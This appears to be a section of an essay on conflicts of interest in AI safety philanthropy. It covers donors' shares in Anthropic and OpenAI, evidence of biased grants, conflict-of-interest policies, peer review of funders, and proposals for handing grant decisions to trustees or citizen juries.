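Informal scrutiny also depends on the donor's willingness to take part. In the forum thread *William_MacAskill’s Quick takes*, one commenter was sad to learn that Moskovitz had left the effective altruism forum, where people could question him about the projects he funded. He was entitled to leave, and nobody could require him to answer questions elsewhere.

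### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. According to Forbes India, he and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said this would let them put any significant return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, though their foundation gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

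The $500 million estimate for the Anthropic stake dates from November 2025. Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion in February 2026, $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026), and about $1.5 trillion when it went public. If the vehicle kept all its shares and later share issues didn't dilute them much, the stake could now be worth $2 billion or more.

Moving the shares means Moskovitz and Tuna don't get richer when Anthropic's value rises. But the amount they can give away still depends on the share price, and that could bias even a donor who wants nothing for herself.

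Suppose a donor has a charitable fund of $1 billion, half of it in AI shares. A group asks her for $2 million to campaign for a halt to frontier development. She thinks the campaign has a 2% chance of success, and that a halt would cut the value of the shares by 40%, or $200 million. The campaign's expected cost to her fund is therefore $4 million on top of the $2 million grant, so it looks three times as expensive to her as to a donor with no AI shares. A grant for research on why models deceive people would not add this expected loss.

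If she counts the loss of $200 million in full, she will undervalue the campaign. She could justify doing so because the money would pay for a lot of safety research, but she would lose it only if the halt succeeded, and then there should be less need for the research.

The same bias could affect how she ranks the risks. Concentration of power is an awkward risk for an investor to put first, because the company she partly owns may be the one gaining the power. Misuse is easier to put first, since the company wants to keep criminals away from its models too. This bias could happen without her noticing. Her friendships with the founders might also affect her judgement more than her shares do.

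Jaan Tallinn invested in the same Anthropic round. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. In an online exchange, he argued that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is more needed if AI advances quickly. The last point is a good reason to own AI shares, because they should be worth most when the danger is greatest. His critic replied that investing looks like an endorsement and makes it harder to speak out against the company later. Tallinn agreed that the appearance of approval had made him hesitate, but it still wasn't obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

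The OpenAI Foundation can't easily separate itself from OpenAI. It controls the company and held roughly a quarter of it after the October 2025 restructuring. Its grants for model safety therefore depend on the value of a business whose models may need restraining.

Anthropic may create a similar problem. In October 2026 it announced that 5% of its shares, worth about $48 billion at its last valuation, would go to a public benefit fund. Pillai (2026), in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, calls this kind of giving reputation management by companies that expect people to hate them for unemployment and data centres. The money could do a lot of good whatever the motive, but a fund that exists to make a company popular would have little reason to support the company's harshest critics.

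### Is there evidence that the shares have influenced grants?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the accusation and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. The refusal alone is weak evidence of that motive. Coefficient turned down Jason Green-Lowe's group for reasons that had nothing to do with Anthropic, such as doubts about the group's political skill, and it may have had similar doubts about PauseAI US.

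Some evidence also counts against the accusation. Moskovitz and Tallinn both gave substantial sums to PauseAI Global in 2026, so the shares haven't stopped either man from funding people who want to halt the industry. But nobody can say how much more they would have given without the shares.

The transfer of Moskovitz's stake allows a rough test of whether the prospect of personal gain had been limiting his grants to groups that want to slow AI development. If it had, those grants should have risen after early 2025, compared with those of a similar donor whose finances hadn't changed. But Good Ventures relaxed several of its other restrictions in the same year, which could also explain any rise, and the obvious donor to compare him with, Tallinn, had invested in the same company.

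A financial stake in one AI company can also create a conflict of interest in work on its competitors. Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, depends heavily on funding from Coefficient. The nonprofit vehicle of Coefficient's main donors held shares in Anthropic, which a damaging report on OpenAI could in theory help. Berger told Smith that Coefficient doesn't have the same personal stakes in the companies' rivalry as others do. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, so it evidently wasn't very worried about the conflict.

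For now, the evidence that shares have biased AI grants is thin, though the incentive is real and growing.

### Reasons, conflict rules and outside judges

Coefficient Giving publishes reasons for many of its grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes what each group of assessors recommended. Neither seems to publish its refusals, which an outsider would need in order to check for bias. If a funder has made 20 grants for testing models and one for slowing AI development, it may have rejected 19 good campaigns for a slowdown, or only one campaign may have applied.

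Naming rejected applicants could hurt their chances with other donors. A funder could avoid this by publishing only the number of refusals in each subject and the main reasons for them, and leaving applicants free to publish their own rejection letters. The stated reasons might not be the real ones, but a pattern across hundreds of applications would be hard to disguise.

Conflict-of-interest rules are more common. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of financial interests and relationships that could affect their work, including ties to relatives, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. Lawyers then recommend a remedy, which can range from disclosing the conflict to the people who approve the grant to taking the investigator off the case. Staff may not trade in companies on a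 restricted list, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

These rules are sensible for employees, who have to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. But the public summary of the policy doesn't mention the donors' own investments, even though Tuna chairs Coefficient. Recusal also works badly for a donor. An investigator with a conflict can pass the file to a colleague, but a donor who avoided every decision that might affect Anthropic would have to step aside from most AI safety grants.

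Grantees can also have rules about whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it is usually stricter than this in practice. The Tarbell Center refuses personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large AI companies. MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety have published no policy on donations from those companies' employees.

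METR's rule as described doesn't mention outside investors such as Tallinn, one of its donors. An evaluator that refused money from everyone with AI shares might struggle to find funding, because so many donors who care about AI risk own them.

Changing the assessors from round to round can keep one person's friendships and prejudices from having too much influence. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors return the next year, but a term limit would be easy to add. Donors would give up more by letting someone else pick the assessors.

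Reich suggests that large foundations volunteer for regular peer review by other foundation leaders or by grantees. Suitable peers are scarce in AI safety, because few people evaluate these grants and many of them have worked together or hope for money from the same source. Someone who has run a medical research fund would know less about AI but could still tell whether a funder was checking its own predictions.

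Such a review wouldn't need to punish failure. Suppose a funder makes 100 independent grants and estimates that each has a 10% chance of success. Ten successes would be in line with that estimate, even if the 90 failures attracted bad press. If only three succeeded, the funder was almost certainly too optimistic, because accurate estimates would lead to so few successes less than 1% of the time. Reviewers could therefore criticise a funder's judgement without discouraging the risks that Reich wants it to take. They would have to score intermediate results, such as whether a government adopted a test, because nobody can observe whether a grant prevented extinction.

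### Giving up the decision

The most demanding remedy is for donors to let other people decide. In Forethought's October 2026 podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider handing off much of their giving, and why they might hesitate. An earlier episode, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, mentions a stronger version, in which a donor irrevocably transfers funds to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

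The main AI donors haven't gone that far. They have delegated most of the work but kept the final say over their grants.

Irrevocably transferring AI shares to a new foundation would deal with conflicts of interest better than any disclosure rule, provided the foundation sold them. MacAskill has argued that large donors should mostly invest now and give once AI is rapidly improving itself. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* says he would have a large donor give perhaps 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30–50%. A donor who follows MacAskill's advice by holding AI shares will have a conflict of interest throughout the years when governments may be deciding how to regulate AI.

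But the new trustees would be no more accountable to the public than the old donor. They might be worse, because a donor can change her mind when the evidence changes, while a constitution written in 2026 could commit them to a ranking of risks that has since become outdated. Reich opposes perpetual foundations for a similar reason. A constitution could set an end date and leave the ranking open, though the donor would still choose the first trustees.

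Saunders-Hastings proposed a more democratic kind of handover in Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*. The government would reduce tax breaks for foundations and use the money for a contest with awards of $10 million or $50 million. Anyone could submit a proposal, and a jury or a lottery would choose the winners. She considers it deeply suspect to assume that rich people are better than other citizens at spending money for the public good.

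Reich answered that public agencies already make grants like these and that politicians interfere with them. The Senate had recently voted to cut nearly all of one agency's funding for political science. A private donor could avoid that problem by giving $10 million to a jury of citizens drawn by lot, advised by experts who could not overrule them. The jury might prefer audits of hiring software to research on loss of control, and a donor who is sure that extinction is the greater danger would have to accept that choice.
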